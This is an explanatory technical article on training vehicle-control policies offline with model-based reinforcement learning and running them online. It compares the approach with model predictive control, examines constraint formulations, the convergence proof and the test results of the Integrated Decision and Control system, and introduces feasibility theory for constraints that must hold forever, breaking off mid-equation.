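# Offline training and online application in model-based reinforcement learning for vehicle control: safety guarantees and their limits

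## What does it mean to train a driving policy offline and apply it online?

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for finding, by trial and error, a rule that maps each situation to an action so as to get the best total score over time. Control engineers work on much the same problem with older tools, under the name of optimal control, and automated driving draws on both fields. A car's computer has to turn sensor measurements into steering and acceleration commands many times a second. Designers can have the car do the most demanding part of that computation as it drives, or do it beforehand on other machines. In the second case, engineers optimise the rule in advance, usually as a neural network, and the car only evaluates it. *Integrated Decision and Control* (Guan, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which presents a design for automated vehicles, calls this arrangement "offline training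 and online application".

### The control loop

Take one car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. Two numbers describe the situation, the gap d to the obstacle and the speed v, and together they make up the state. The action is the acceleration a, which is negative when the car brakes. A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and the action. With a time step Δt of 0.1 seconds, a crude one is

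dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − vₜΔt,  vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + aₜΔt.

The objective expresses what the designer wants the car to do well as a cost per time step. Suppose it is (v − 20)² + a², which penalises departures from 20 metres per second and harsh pedal use. A constraint is a condition that the car must meet even if breaking it would lower the cost. Here, the gap must stay at 2 metres or more. Without this constraint, the car would minimise the cost by holding 20 metres per second straight through the obstacle. *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2023) similarly warns that a self-driving car can earn a high reward by driving fast, which makes a collision more likely.

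A policy π is a function that takes the state and returns the action. Every 0.1 seconds, the car measures its state, the policy returns an acceleration, and the brakes or motor apply it. A realistic version has more variables. Guan and colleagues describe the car by its position in two coordinates, forward and sideways velocity, heading and rate of turn, and use front-wheel angle and acceleration as the commands. Disturbances such as wind also affect the motion, and sensors measure only part of the state, with noise, so in practice an estimator often sits between the sensors and the policy.

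A car can satisfy the constraint now and still be unable to avoid a crash. If its brakes can deliver 8 m/s², a car at 20 m/s needs 25 metres to stop. At a gap of 15 metres, it still satisfies the 2-metre rule, but no action can prevent the crash. A policy's feasible region is the set of states from which that policy satisfies the constraint at every later step.

### Policies, value functions and models

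To compare actions whose consequences arrive later, reinforcement learning uses a value function. For a given policy, V(s) is the expected total cost from state s onwards:

V(s) = E[ l(s₀, a₀) + γ l(s₁, a₁) + γ² l(s₂, a₂) + … ],  s₀ = s,

where l is the cost per step and γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that gives later costs less weight. (Much of the literature maximises rewards instead of minimising costs, which only flips the sign.) The best achievable value function V* satisfies the Bellman equation, V*(s) = min over a of { l(s, a) + γ V*(s′) }, where s′ is the next state, or an average over next states if the motion is random. The equation reduces a long planning problem to a single step. Braking at a gap of 30 metres costs something immediately, and the term V*(s′) carries the information that not braking leads to states with much worse costs ahead.

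Storing V* for every combination of continuous quantities is impossible, so engineers approximate it. In an actor-critic method, one network (the critic) estimates the value function and another (the actor) is the policy. Training adjusts the critic until its estimate for a state matches the cost of one step plus its estimate for the next state. It also adjusts the actor towards actions that have a lower cost according to the critic. After training, the policy alone is enough to drive the car.

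Model-free reinforcement learning trains a policy from sampled transitions alone, without representing how the vehicle moves. Model-based reinforcement learning uses a dynamics model, and *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways of using it. The policy can train on transitions predicted by the model as well as real ones, or the controller can search through the model for a good action each time it must act. Only the first use cleanly separates training from driving. The label "model-free" can be misleading, because many successful model-free applications still train in a simulation, which is itself a model, as *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) points out.

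### Optimising on the vehicle instead

The main alternative to a precomputed policy is model predictive control (MPC), which solves an optimisation problem on the vehicle at every time step. For the car and the obstacle it works like this:

1. Measure the current gap and speed.
2. Find the sequence of, say, 30 accelerations (three seconds' worth) with the lowest predicted cost, subject to the dynamics model and to a gap of at least 2 metres at each predicted step.
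3. Apply the first acceleration and discard the other 29.
4. Measure again and solve the problem again.

The plan stops at a horizon, so the controller needs another way to account for what happens afterwards. With a one-second horizon, a car travelling at 20 m/s plans only 20 metres ahead, so the obstacle first affects the plan at a gap of 22 metres. The car needs 25 metres to stop, so it will hit the obstacle at about 7 m/s even if it brakes fully from then on. Designers therefore add a terminal cost, which approximates the value function at the end of the plan, or a terminal constraint, which requires the plan to end somewhere safe.

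At each step, MPC computes what to do in the car's current state. Training a policy means optimising the weights of a network so that it outputs good actions across a distribution of states. Training takes far more computation in total, but it happens only once and is not done on the car.

A policy trained offline computes its output faster than MPC and in more predictable time. Reiter and colleagues note that engineers can usually put a tight bound on a network's computation time, whereas the solving time for a nonlinear MPC problem is often unbounded, and outside special classes of problem the solver isn't guaranteed to return even a feasible plan. However, an MPC plan, when the solver finds one, satisfies the constraints according to the model, while a network's output may violate them because nothing checks it explicitly. MPC also adapts more easily to changes. If the road turns wet,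 an engineer or an estimator can lower the friction value in the model and the next solution uses it, while a policy needs retraining unless friction was among its inputs. In their admittedly simplified comparison, Reiter and colleagues count adaptability, generalisation and constraint handling as strengths of MPC, and low online computation as the strength of reinforcement learning. MPC's guarantees also depend on a model, so a wrong model is a problem for both methods.

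Model predictive control (MPC) can also move the optimisation off the vehicle. For small linear problems, explicit MPC computes the exact control law in advance by dividing the state space into regions, each with its own linear formula. For larger problems, engineers run an MPC solver on many sampled states beforehand and fit a neural network to the solutions.

Besides speed, the split has two advantages. First, reinforcement learning needs experience of bad outcomes, which is dangerous to collect on a public road. A learner that explores will sometimes brake late, on purpose or at random, to find out what happens. *ReSim* (2025), a paper on simulating driving scenes, describes collecting diverse hazardous manoeuvres in the real world as infeasible. In a model, the car in the example can hit the obstacle ten thousand times without injury or damage. Second, the policy is easier to test. Once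 training stops, it is a fixed function, so the same state always gives the same action, provided the designers switch off any randomness used for exploration. Engineers can run it through a million test states and install exactly the version that passed, whereas a policy that keeps learning on the road becomes a different function from the one they tested.

### Two meanings of "offline"

The word "offline" causes confusion here because two research communities use it for different things.

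In control engineering, "offline" usually refers to computation done before deployment, and "online" to computation done on the running system. A policy trained for months in an interactive simulator that then drives with frozen weights is offline-trained in this sense.

In machine learning, reinforcement learning is offline when the learner receives a fixed set of recorded transitions, such as logs from human drivers, and cannot try an action to see the result. Schoellig and colleagues explain that training in an interactive simulator is *online* in this sense, because the learner can try its own actions there. A control engineer would therefore call a simulator-trained policy offline, while a machine-learning researcher would call it online. Conversely, a company can learn a policy from logs alone and then let it continue learning in the vehicle.

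Below, "offline training" has the control engineer's meaning, and "offline reinforcement learning" means learning from a fixed set of recorded data. The difference matters for safety because a learner with only a log cannot find out what an action would do if no driver in the log took it, whereas a learner with a simulator can test the action and get the simulator's prediction.

### What the policy practises on

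Offline training needs some stand-in for the vehicle and its surroundings, and the choice determines which errors the policy inherits.

A physics model is a short set of equations from mechanics. The usual one for cars is the bicycle model, which merges the two front wheels into one and the two rear wheels into one, and predicts sideways motion and turning from mass, geometry and tyre stiffness. It is fast to compute, its quantities have physical meanings, and an engineer can say roughly when it will be inaccurate. For example, a linear tyre model becomes less accurate as the tyres approach the limit of their grip. Other road users need a separate model, which may simply assume constant speed and a constant rate of turn.

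A learned model is a network fitted to recorded transitions, so that its predicted next state lies close to the recorded one. Engineers can also keep the physics equations and train the network only to correct their errors. When the input is camera images, the model often compresses them into an internal state and predicts how that state evolves. Researchers call this a world model. *Vehicle Dynamics Embedded World Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) cites MILE as a driving example, which learns the transition model and the driving behaviour jointly from recorded datasets. The survey *World Models* (2026) observes that a model with low reconstruction error is not necessarily the most useful one for optimising a policy. For the car in the example, a model could predict the sky and the buildings very well but get the gap slightly wrong.

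A simulator is a program that engineers can run forward but may not be able to write as tidy equations. It can contain logical rules, other vehicles with scripted behaviour, and detailed tyre and suspension models. Most of these are hard to handle in MPC, because its solvers typically need smooth functions and their derivatives at every step. Offline training does not need the simulator to be smooth or differentiable, and its computations have no deadline.

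The remaining variants keep part of the optimisation on the vehicle. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) describes a scheme of "off-line training" and "on-line play" modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess and Go program. Training produces a value function, which the program uses during play to score the positions it reaches by searching several moves ahead. Training also produces a policy that can pick a move instantly, but the program does not play that policy's moves directly because errors in the trained network make them too inaccurate. This is a serious argument against running a policy alone, at least where there is time to search. A car has less time than a chess player, and for control problems *Rollout Then Optimize* (2025) proposes simulating the learned policy forward and then applying a single correction step to the result, which takes less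 computation than solving the full MPC problem. Other designs continue training the model or the policy on data from the deployed vehicle. They can adapt to what the designers did not foresee, but they lose the fixed function that made testing simple.

### Three kinds of constraint

The 2-metre rule can be included in the optimisation in at least three ways, and a claim that a policy "satisfies the constraints" means little unless the reader knows which one was used.

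- A state constraint requires dₜ ≥ 2 at every time step of every run.
- A probability constraint, or chance constraint, requires that the probability of dₜ < 2 at any step of the run is at most δ.
- An expected-cost constraint assigns a cost c to violations, for example 1 for each step with dₜ < 2 and 0 otherwise, and requires that the expected sum of c over a run is at most some limit D.

Zhao and colleagues treat collision avoidance as a state constraint because whether a car has hit something depends only on its present state. Expected-cost constraints are better suited to budgets. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car whose total energy use before it reaches a charger must stay below what the battery holds. Expected-cost constraints are still among the most common formulations in safe reinforcement learning, even for collisions. Wachi, Shen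 and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this popularity to mathematical convenience, since the expected sum of costs has the same form as a value function and can be handled by the same algorithms.

A constraint on expected cost can accept a policy that crashes and reject one that never does. Suppose each time step within 2 metres of the obstacle has a cost of 1, and the limit D on expected cost per approach is 0.1. Policy A stops well clear of the obstacle in 99 approaches out of 100, but in the remaining one it crashes after 5 time steps inside the 2-metre zone. Its expected cost is 0.01 × 5 = 0.05, so it meets the constraint. Policy B steers around the obstacle and never crashes, but in one approach out of ten it passes at 1.9 metres and spends 2 time steps inside the zone. Its expected cost is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2, so it violates the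 constraint.

A designer could fix this case by assigning a crash a much higher cost than a near miss. Discounting creates a second, less obvious problem. Suppose γ = 0.99 and a crash counts as a single unsafe step. A policy that crashes 300 steps (30 seconds) into every run then has a discounted expected cost of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05, so it also meets the limit.

Expected costs do carry some information about probabilities. Wachi and colleagues use the inequality

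P(at least one unsafe step) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps],

which holds because a run with any violation contributes at least 1 to the count. Without discounting, a limit of 0.1 on the expected number of unsafe steps therefore caps the share of runs with a violation at 10 per cent, and a limit of zero rules violations out (strictly, it gives them probability zero). *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds a chance constraint on this. Over the T + 1 steps of a run, each unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T + 1) and each safe step costs −δ/(T + 1), and the expected total may not exceed zero. The total works out as the number of unsafe steps minus δ, so the requirement forces the expected number of unsafe steps, and with it the probability of any violation, down to δ or less. With discounting the guarantee holds only up to an error that shrinks as γ approaches 1. And the implication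 runs one way. With δ = 0.02, policy A satisfies the chance constraint, since it violates the rule in 1 per cent of runs, yet it fails the cost version, because 0.05 exceeds 0.02.

A chance constraint can mislead if it is unclear whether its violation probability applies to each time step or to the whole run. If the probability is 0.001 at each step and the steps are independent, the probability of at least one violation in 300 steps is about 26 per cent. Still, a probability is sometimes the strongest guarantee possible. If the model allows disturbances of any size, however rare, then typically no policy can keep the gap above 2 metres in every run, and a state constraint becomes meaningful only once the designer assumes a bound on the disturbances.

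### Distribution shift

Offline training optimises a policy for the situations that come up in training. Distribution shift is a difference between training and deployment in the states, dynamics or surroundings. In the example, the states shift if the car meets the obstacle at 30 m/s when training never went above 20 m/s. The surroundings shift if the obstacle is a cyclist who swerves, and the dynamics shift if the road is wet. Suppose the policy learned on a dry road to brake fully from 20 m/s at a gap of 30 metres, which leaves 5 metres to spare. If a wet road halves the available deceleration to 4 m/s², the policy still brakes at 30 metres, but the car needs 50 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at nearly 13 m/s.

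Reiter and colleagues say that learned policies can generalise somewhat beyond their training distribution, but with hardly any predictable behaviour or guarantees, so practitioners often need to make sure that training covers what the vehicle will encounter. Testing does not solve this problem if engineers draw the test states from the same distribution as the training states, since a million dry-road approaches do not show how the policy will behave on a wet road.

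In offline reinforcement learning, the policy itself can cause distribution shift, even if external conditions such as the weather stay the same. Optimisation moves the policy away from the recorded drivers' actions and towards those with higher predicted reward, and so into states and actions for which the log has little or no data. If a learned model overestimates the reward there, optimisation will tend to steer the policy towards those errors. Researchers call this model exploitation.

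## How is such a policy trained and run?

Integrated Decision and Control, a 2021 design by Guan and colleagues at Tsinghua University, shows both offline training and online application in one system. It is old for this field, but the group published its equations, training settings and a convergence proof, so readers can check what the method establishes. The system drives a car left, right or straight through a busy intersection with traffic lights.

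A planning layer generates candidate paths from the map alone, without considering moving traffic. Each path is a smooth curve to one of the exit lanes, with a target speed. The simulations use three paths per manoeuvre, which engineers can compute beforehand and store in the map. A tracking layer then chooses one path and follows it while avoiding other vehicles. All the learning takes place in the tracking layer.

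### The tracking problem

Take a single path. Over 25 steps of 0.1 seconds, the problem is to find the commands u₀ to u₂₄, each a front-wheel angle and an acceleration, that minimise

J = Σ [ (rᵢ − xᵢ)ᵀ Q (rᵢ − xᵢ) + uᵢᵀ R uᵢ ],  i = 0, …, 24.

Here xᵢ is the car's predicted state at step i, and rᵢ is the nearest point on the path, together with its target speed and heading. Q and R are diagonal matrices, so J is a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands. Being 1 metre off in one coordinate adds 0.04 to J per step, the same as driving 2 m/s too slowly.

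The constraints require the car to stay clear of other vehicles and the road edge. Guan and colleagues cover each vehicle with two circles of radius 2.5 metres, one near the front and one near the rear, and forbid the car's circles to overlap another vehicle's. This gives four conditions per vehicle at each step. For a left turn the system considers eight other vehicles, which gives 800 conditions over the 2.5-second horizon, not counting those for the road edges. The system represents a red light by placing two imaginary vehicles on the stop line, so it needs no separate rule for one. These are state constraints, but they cover only the next 2.5 seconds, and the problem has no terminal constraint.

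A bicycle model with linear tyres predicts the car's motion. The sideways force on an axle equals a stiffness times the slip angle, which is the angle between the direction the wheel points and the direction it travels. In the model this force keeps growing with the slip angle, whereas on a real tyre it levels off as the tyre reaches the limit of its grip. The equations contain no friction coefficient. With the published values (1,520 kilograms, 155,495 newtons per radian), the modelled force on the front axle reaches the limit of grip on dry asphalt at a slip angle of about 3 degrees, if the friction coefficient is 1. The model also assumes that the car delivers any commanded acceleration at once.

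The prediction for other vehicles is cruder. It assumes that each keeps its current speed and turns at a fixed rate set by its route. A car going straight has a turn rate of zero, and a left-turning car inside the intersection follows a circle with a radius of about 27 metres. The system therefore has to know every vehicle's route, and in the prediction no vehicle reacts to another. If an oncoming car at 10 m/s brakes at 4 m/s², it stops after 12.5 metres, but the model predicts that it will travel 25 metres in the 2.5 seconds. The computer measures everything again after 0.1 seconds, when the error is only 2 centimetres, so the policy can correct its later actions, although it chose the first one using the wrong forecast.

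### One network for all states

MPC would have to solve this problem once for every candidate path at each time step. Guan and colleagues replace the free commands with the output of a policy network π with weights θ, and look for the weights that do best on average over a distribution d of starting states:

minimise over θ: E[ Σ l(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ],  s₀ drawn from d,

subject to sᵢ₊₁ = f(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) and gₑ(sᵢ) ≥ 0 for every constraint e.

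The cost l is the same weighted sum as before, f combines the car model with the traffic prediction, and gₑ is negative when the car breaks constraint e. For a left turn, the input s has 41 numbers: six for the car, four for each of the eight other vehicles, and three for the car's errors relative to the path. Because the input includes those errors, one network can guide the car along any of the paths. The network is small, with two hidden layers of 256 units each.

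Training alternates between collecting states and improving the networks. To collect states, the current policy drives along randomly chosen paths in SUMO, an open-source traffic simulator, in traffic of 800 vehicles per hour on each lane, and the computer stores the states that come up. To improve the policy, the training algorithm draws 1,024 stored states and uses the model to simulate 25 steps from each, with the policy choosing the actions. The equations in f are differentiable, so the chain rule gives the gradient of the whole 2.5-second cost with respect to the weights. A model-free learner has no such equations, so it must estimate the direction of improvement from sampled outcomes.

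The policy therefore practises on situations generated by SUMO but learns from consequences calculated with the equations. SUMO's drivers follow and brake for other cars, but in f a driver who would have yielded keeps going, so the gradient doesn't reflect the yielding.

A value network learns alongside the policy. For each state, it predicts the total cost l that the policy will accumulate over the 25 steps.

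Averaging over states does not make the policy worse in any state if the network is flexible enough to output the best action in each state separately. A real network has limited capacity, so accepting worse actions in rare states can improve the average if it allows better actions in common ones.

### The penalty method

Plain gradient descent minimises a function and has no built-in way to respect constraints. Guan and colleagues therefore add the violations to the cost:

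Jₚ(θ, ρ) = E[ Σ l(sᵢ, π(sᵢ)) ] + ρ E[ Σ Σₑ max(0, −gₑ(sᵢ))² ].

The added term is zero when the car meets a constraint and grows with the square of the violation when it does not. The penalty factor ρ sets how much violations matter. Training starts with ρ = 1 and multiplies it by 1.1 after every 10,000 gradient updates, for a total of 200,000 updates. Raising ρ gradually lets the policy learn to follow the path before the penalty dominates the cost.

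A one-dimensional case shows why ρ has to grow. Suppose the designer wants to make a gap x as small as possible, with cost x², but no smaller than 2 metres. Below 2 metres the penalised cost is x² + ρ(2 − x)², which is lowest at x = 2ρ/(1 + ρ). The best gap is 1 metre with ρ = 1, 1.74 metres with ρ = 6.7, and 1.98 metres with ρ = 100. The optimum approaches 2 metres but never reaches it, because a squared penalty is almost flat near the limit. The shortfall also depends on the weights. If the cost is 0.04x², using the weight that Guan and colleagues put on position errors, ρ = 6.7 already gives 1.99 metres.

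### What the convergence theorem proves

Guan and colleagues prove that the method converges, under one main assumption. Call the 10,000 updates at one value of ρ a round, and let θₖ be the weights after round k. The assumption is that

Jₚ(θₖ, ρₖ) ≤ min over θ of Jₚ(θ, ρₖ) + Δₖ,

where the errors Δₖ never increase and have a finite sum. If the cost and the penalty are also continuous in the weights, the limit of any convergent subsequence of θ₁, θ₂, … is an optimal solution of the constrained problem.

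The core of the argument is short. Let J* be the lowest cost of any policy that satisfies all the constraints. Such a policy has no penalty, so its penalised cost is J* whatever the value of ρ, and the minimum of Jₚ cannot be higher than J*. After round k, the cost plus ρₖ times the penalty is thus at most J* + Δₖ. Since the cost is never negative,

penalty(θₖ) ≤ (J* + Δₖ) / ρₖ,

and as ρₖ goes to infinity the penalty goes to zero.

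The assumption already contains most of the result, because it requires every round to end close to the *global* minimum over all possible weights. This is hard to guarantee. The penalised cost of a neural network is not convex, so gradient descent can settle in a poor local minimum, and nobody can compute the true minimum to check how far away it is.

The published training run also stops a long way from infinity. Twenty multiplications by 1.1 bring ρ to about 6.7, at which point the inequality only bounds the average penalty by roughly 15 per cent of J*. In the experiments the penalty did fall to approximately zero, which is much better than the bound, but the theorem doesn't explain it. (In a follow-up from the same year, Ren, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Self-learned Intelligence for Integrated Decision and Control of Automated Vehicles*, list the same multiplier applied every 100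 updates. Taken literally, this would push ρ to about 10⁸³, more than a single-precision number can hold, so presumably they capped it or the printed interval is wrong.)

The proof also assumes that some policy satisfies every constraint from every state in the distribution. The car from the earlier example, 15 metres from an obstacle at 20 m/s, cannot avoid a crash. If the training samples include such states, J* does not exist and the theorem does not apply.

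Even a perfect result would describe only the average violation in the model. As with an expected-cost constraint, only an average of exactly zero would rule out violations. An average of 0.001 metres could mean a tiny violation in every state or a violation of a full metre in one state out of a thousand.

Guan and colleagues write that "there is no strict safety guarantee of the policy" and give two reasons. First, the constraint should hold at every point of a continuous state space, which amounts to infinitely many constraints, but training checks only a finite sample. Second, the network is equivalent to the per-state optimum only if it has unlimited fitting power, which no real network has. They therefore add a safety filter, which changes the policy's command when the model predicts a collision within the next few steps.

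### What the car computes

At each time step, the vehicle's computer assembles one input per candidate path, evaluates the value network on each input and picks the path with the lowest value. It then evaluates the policy network on that path's input, passes the resulting command through the safety filter and sends the filtered command to the steering and the motor or brakes.

The value network predicts only the cost l, with no penalty term, so traffic affects the choice of path indirectly. If a vehicle blocks a path, a good policy slows down or swerves, which increases its tracking errors and worsens the path's value. But if the policy has wrongly learned to drive on, the errors stay small, and the blocked path can look like the best one.

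Guan and colleagues call the system interpretable because its two networks approximate quantities with a definite meaning, the optimal cost and the optimal action, which an engineer can also compute by MPC and compare with the networks' outputs. In the episode they show, MPC and the networks chose the same path, and their steering and acceleration followed similar curves. Ren and colleagues repeated the comparison on one randomly chosen left turn and got a similar result. These two episodes illustrate that the networks can closely match MPC, but they provide little evidence about whether this holds in rare states.

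### Computing time

In the comparison by Guan and colleagues, the networks took under 10 milliseconds per step on a laptop processor, and MPC took about 1,000. In that time, a car at 10 m/s travels less than 10 centimetres with the network and about 10 metres with MPC. If the time step were 100 milliseconds, MPC would take ten times as long as the step allows. MPC's solving time also rises sharply with the number of constraints. The network's computation stays the same however crowded the intersection is, although this is partly because its input has room for only a fixed number of vehicles.

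The factor of 100 flatters the networks somewhat. The MPC side used Ipopt, a general-purpose solver, on the full nonlinear problem, and solved it once for each path. Sivashangaran, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Vehicle Collision Avoidance With Racing Parameterized Deep Reinforcement Learning*, timed a simpler MPC controller with a linear bicycle model and a horizon of 10 steps. On an NVIDIA Jetson Orin, a computer built for robots and vehicles, it needed 13.2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for most driving. Their trained policy needed 0.206 milliseconds, 64 times less. (They trained it without a model, but that makes no difference to how long a network takes to run.)

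The simplification may have made the MPC controller worse at avoiding collisions. In tests with one-tenth-scale cars, it avoided an oncoming car in 1 of 10 trials, compared with 6 of 10 for the better of two trained policies. The difference was only one trial in ten when the other car came from the side. Sivashangaran and colleagues attribute the head-on failures to computing time. That is hard to believe at these speeds, because two cars driving towards each other, each at 1 m/s, get less than 3 centimetres closer in 13.2 milliseconds. The linear model or the short horizon seems a more likely cause, but ten trials per direction are too few to be sure.

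Other groups still run the optimisation on the vehicle. *UDMC* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses nearly the same car model as Guan and colleagues but solves one optimal control problem in real time, in the driving simulator CARLA. It represents other road users and traffic rules by potential functions, which are penalties that grow as the car comes too close. This gives the solver one smooth problem instead of several with hundreds of hard constraints each, but it also lets the solver trade distance from a pedestrian against progress. Liu, Chen and colleagues also object that learning-based methods have trouble adapting to varied driving scenarios. Because *UDMC* runs in real time, the need for speed alone does not force designers to train offline. The case for offline training is strongest when the problem has many hard constraints and several alternative paths, and an engineer doesn't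 want to simplify it.

### Results in simulation

Guan and colleagues ran 100 simulated crossings with their system and with two others, a rule-based method and a model-free policy. The rule-based method searches for a collision-free trajectory with the A* algorithm and follows it with a conventional feedback controller. The model-free policy learned from a reward of 100 for crossing safely and −100 for a collision.

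| | Integrated Decision and Control | Rule-based | Model-free learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 0 | 0 | 31 |
| Red lights run | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| Decisions that took over 1 s | 0 | 13 | 0 |
| Average time to cross | 7.86 s | 24.4 s | 6.73 s |
| Computing time (upper quantile) | 5.81 ms | 73.99 ms | 4.91 ms |
| Acceleration index (lower is smoother) | 1.84 | 1.41 | 3.21 |

The rule-based method had no collisions either, and it drove more smoothly. The model-based policy needed less computing time and crossed faster, since the rule-based car tended to stop and wait. The model-based policy was also much safer than the model-free one, but the use of a model was not the only difference between them. The model-based policy had explicit constraints and a safety filter, while the model-free policy had a single reward at the end of the run, and the paper describes no filter for it. The test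 traffic came from the same simulator as the training traffic, and 100 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to about 3 per cent.

*A Comprehensive Comparison of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Autonomous Driving* (Xie and Liu, 2026) compares learning with and without a model. It gave four methods the same reward, the same basic network design and the same intersection, with no traffic lights and four other vehicles at constant speed. Xie and Liu also computed near-optimal solutions with a slow search method, which found a collision-free way across from all 4,500 test and validation states. A model-based policy came closest to these solutions. To train it, the computer takes a state, tries each of nine possible accelerations in the model, follows the current policy to the end of each run, and teaches the network to pick the acceleration that turned out best.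 This method also had the most stable training, but it needed the most data, since one training target can take up to 9 × 80 = 720 simulated steps where the model-free methods use one. A simulator can produce that much data fairly easily. However, the model in this study was exact, so the result only shows how much an accurate model helps.

The other model-based method in the study learns only a value function, so it still has to query the model at every decision.

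The zero in the table did not hold in a harder test, in which Ren and colleagues added cyclists, pedestrians and simulated sensors with noise, limited range and blocked views. In 100 crossings, the original way of describing the traffic led to 8 collisions and 3 red-light violations, against 2 collisions for SUMO's rule-based driver. They attribute the failures to the network's input, which listed the nearest 8 vehicles, 4 cyclists and 4 pedestrians in order of distance. When two pedestrians swap places in that order, the input jumps even though the road scene has hardly changed, and the steering command can jump too. Ren and colleagues then passed the data for each road user through a small encoding network and added up the results, so that order no longer matters and the number of road users can vary. This reduced the collisions to 1, with an average computing time of 7.24 milliseconds.

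### The road test

Guan and colleagues also installed the networks in a Changan CS55, a production car, and tested it at a real intersection, using satellite positioning accurate enough to locate the car within its lane. The car crossed without a collision or a traffic violation in all nine runs, three for each manoeuvre. Every computation finished within 15 milliseconds on a modest industrial computer.

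For legal reasons, the team used SUMO to simulate the surrounding traffic and the signals instead of using the intersection's real ones. The computer placed the real car's measured position among the simulated vehicles. In one left turn, the car slowed for a fast oncoming vehicle and switched to a path that passed behind it, then accelerated to cross ahead of a slower one. The runs test whether a policy trained on the bicycle model can handle a real car's steering, brakes and delays in ordinary driving, but not how it copes with real drivers or with cameras and radar that miss things.

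The sensor-noise test addresses part of that gap. In left turns, the team added random errors to the policy's inputs at seven levels, from none up to a standard deviation of 30 centimetres in each coordinate of the other vehicles' positions and 8.4 degrees in their headings. Up to level 3, which is half the maximum, the car's steering, acceleration, sideways speed and rate of turn showed no significant change. Above that they fluctuated more, mainly because the steering reacted to the noise, but stayed within a range that the team considered reasonable. The test measured the car's stability, not how close the car came to other vehicles, and it had only one run per level. The errors were also independent from step to step, so they partly average out, unlike the error of failing to detect a cyclist.

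### What came after

The same group first extended the design to cyclists and pedestrians in *Integrated Decision and Control at Multi-Lane Intersections with Mixed Traffic Flow* (Jiang, Ren and colleagues, 2021), which used a separate policy for each manoeuvre. Ren and colleagues replaced that paper's way of listing road users.

Guan, Tang and colleagues (2022) made a larger change in *Integrated Decision and Control for High-Level Automated Vehicles by Mixed Policy Gradient*. They concede that the original could never get better than its hand-written model, however much it drove. The new version takes a weighted average of two gradients, with the weights set by a rule. One gradient comes from the equations, as before. The other comes from a network that estimates long-run costs from transitions recorded in the simulator, where the other vehicles do react. Errors in the equations then matter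 less, though the recorded data are still simulated.

The 2022 version also replaces the squared penalty with one proportional to the expected total violation. In the one-dimensional example, the penalised cost becomes x² + ρ(2 − x) for x below 2, and its minimum is at exactly 2 metres for any ρ of 4 or more. So a finite penalty factor can be enough if the measure of violation grows in proportion to the shortfall.

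For the road test, the team installed this version in a Volvo XC60 with sensors and perception software from DiDi, the Chinese ride-hailing company. This time the other road users were real. In 32 staged scenarios at an intersection with traffic lights, the car had no collisions and ran no red lights, and computing took 13.12 milliseconds on average. In the scenario the paper describes in detail, the team had decided beforehand who would yield to whom, so it was still less demanding than ordinary traffic.

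In *FAST* (Wang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), two of the original developers, Guan and Li, worked with DiDi on a rather different approach. They fine-tune a pre-trained transformer, the type of network behind language models, to plan the car's motion. The fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning in a simulator, on recorded situations in which a human driver had to take over. The paper is mainly about training speed. When many simulated clips run in parallel and one ends early in a crash, a simple implementation restarts them all. FAST waits until 60 per cent of the clips have ended. Until then, finished clips idle, and the idle steps are left out of the learning. With ten clips in parallel, this cut the time per training round from 190 to 98 seconds without lowering the average reward. All the evaluation took place in simulation.

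This version drops the explicit constraints of 2021. Collisions, red lights, route-keeping and comfort are terms in one weighted reward, so a large enough gain in one can in principle outweigh a loss in another. With a discount factor of 0.8, a collision ten steps ahead counts for only about 11 per cent as much as an immediate one. Other work from the Tsinghua group continues to address the constrained problem. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) examines safe exploration when the model itself is uncertain, a case that the 2021 theorem does not cover.

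## What must hold for constraints to be satisfied forever?

The constraints in Integrated Decision and Control cover only the next 2.5 seconds, so a car can satisfy all of them and still be unable to stop afterwards. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) describe such a car as "doomed to crash" in *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng et al., first released in 2024, revised January 2026) gives the conditions that must hold for a constraint to be satisfied at every future step. The existing theory for model predictive control (MPC) covers only policies that solve a particular optimisation problem. The new theory also covers policies that do not yet solve one, such as a network early in training.

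### How much room a braking car needs

Their main example is again a car driving straight towards a stationary obstacle. The brakes deliver up to 10 m/s² on a dry road, the gap d must not fall below zero, and the reward is −a², so the car prefers to brake as little as possible. From speed v, full braking takes a distance of v²/(2 × 10), so the car is safe if

d ≥ v²/20.

This gives 5 metres at 10 m/s and 20 metres at 20 m/s.

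The computer model is the same as in the first braking example, with steps of 0.1 seconds, so full braking reduces the speed by 1 m/s in each step. Starting at 20 m/s, the car covers 0.1 × (20 + 19 + … + 1) = 21 metres before it stops. This is one metre more than under continuous braking, because the model moves the car for a whole step at the speed it had at the beginning of that step. If the model used the speed at the end of the step, the distance would be 19 metres. For whole-number speeds, the exact stopping distance in this model is v²/20 + v/20.

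### The problem on the road and the problem in training

Yang and colleagues separate two optimisation problems. The real-time problem describes what the car has to do on the road:

maximise E[ Σ γⁱ r(xₜ₊ᵢ, uₜ₊ᵢ) ], subject to xₜ₊ᵢ₊₁ = f(xₜ₊ᵢ, uₜ₊ᵢ) and h(xₜ₊ᵢ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, 2, …, ∞.

Here x is the state, u the action, r the reward and f the dynamics. The function h is positive when the car violates the constraint, so in the braking example h = −d. Nobody can check infinitely many conditions one by one, so designers solve a substitute, which the paper calls the virtual-time problem. It has the same f, but its constraint covers a finite number of steps:

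g(xᵢ|ₜ) ≤ 0 for i = 0, 1, …, n,

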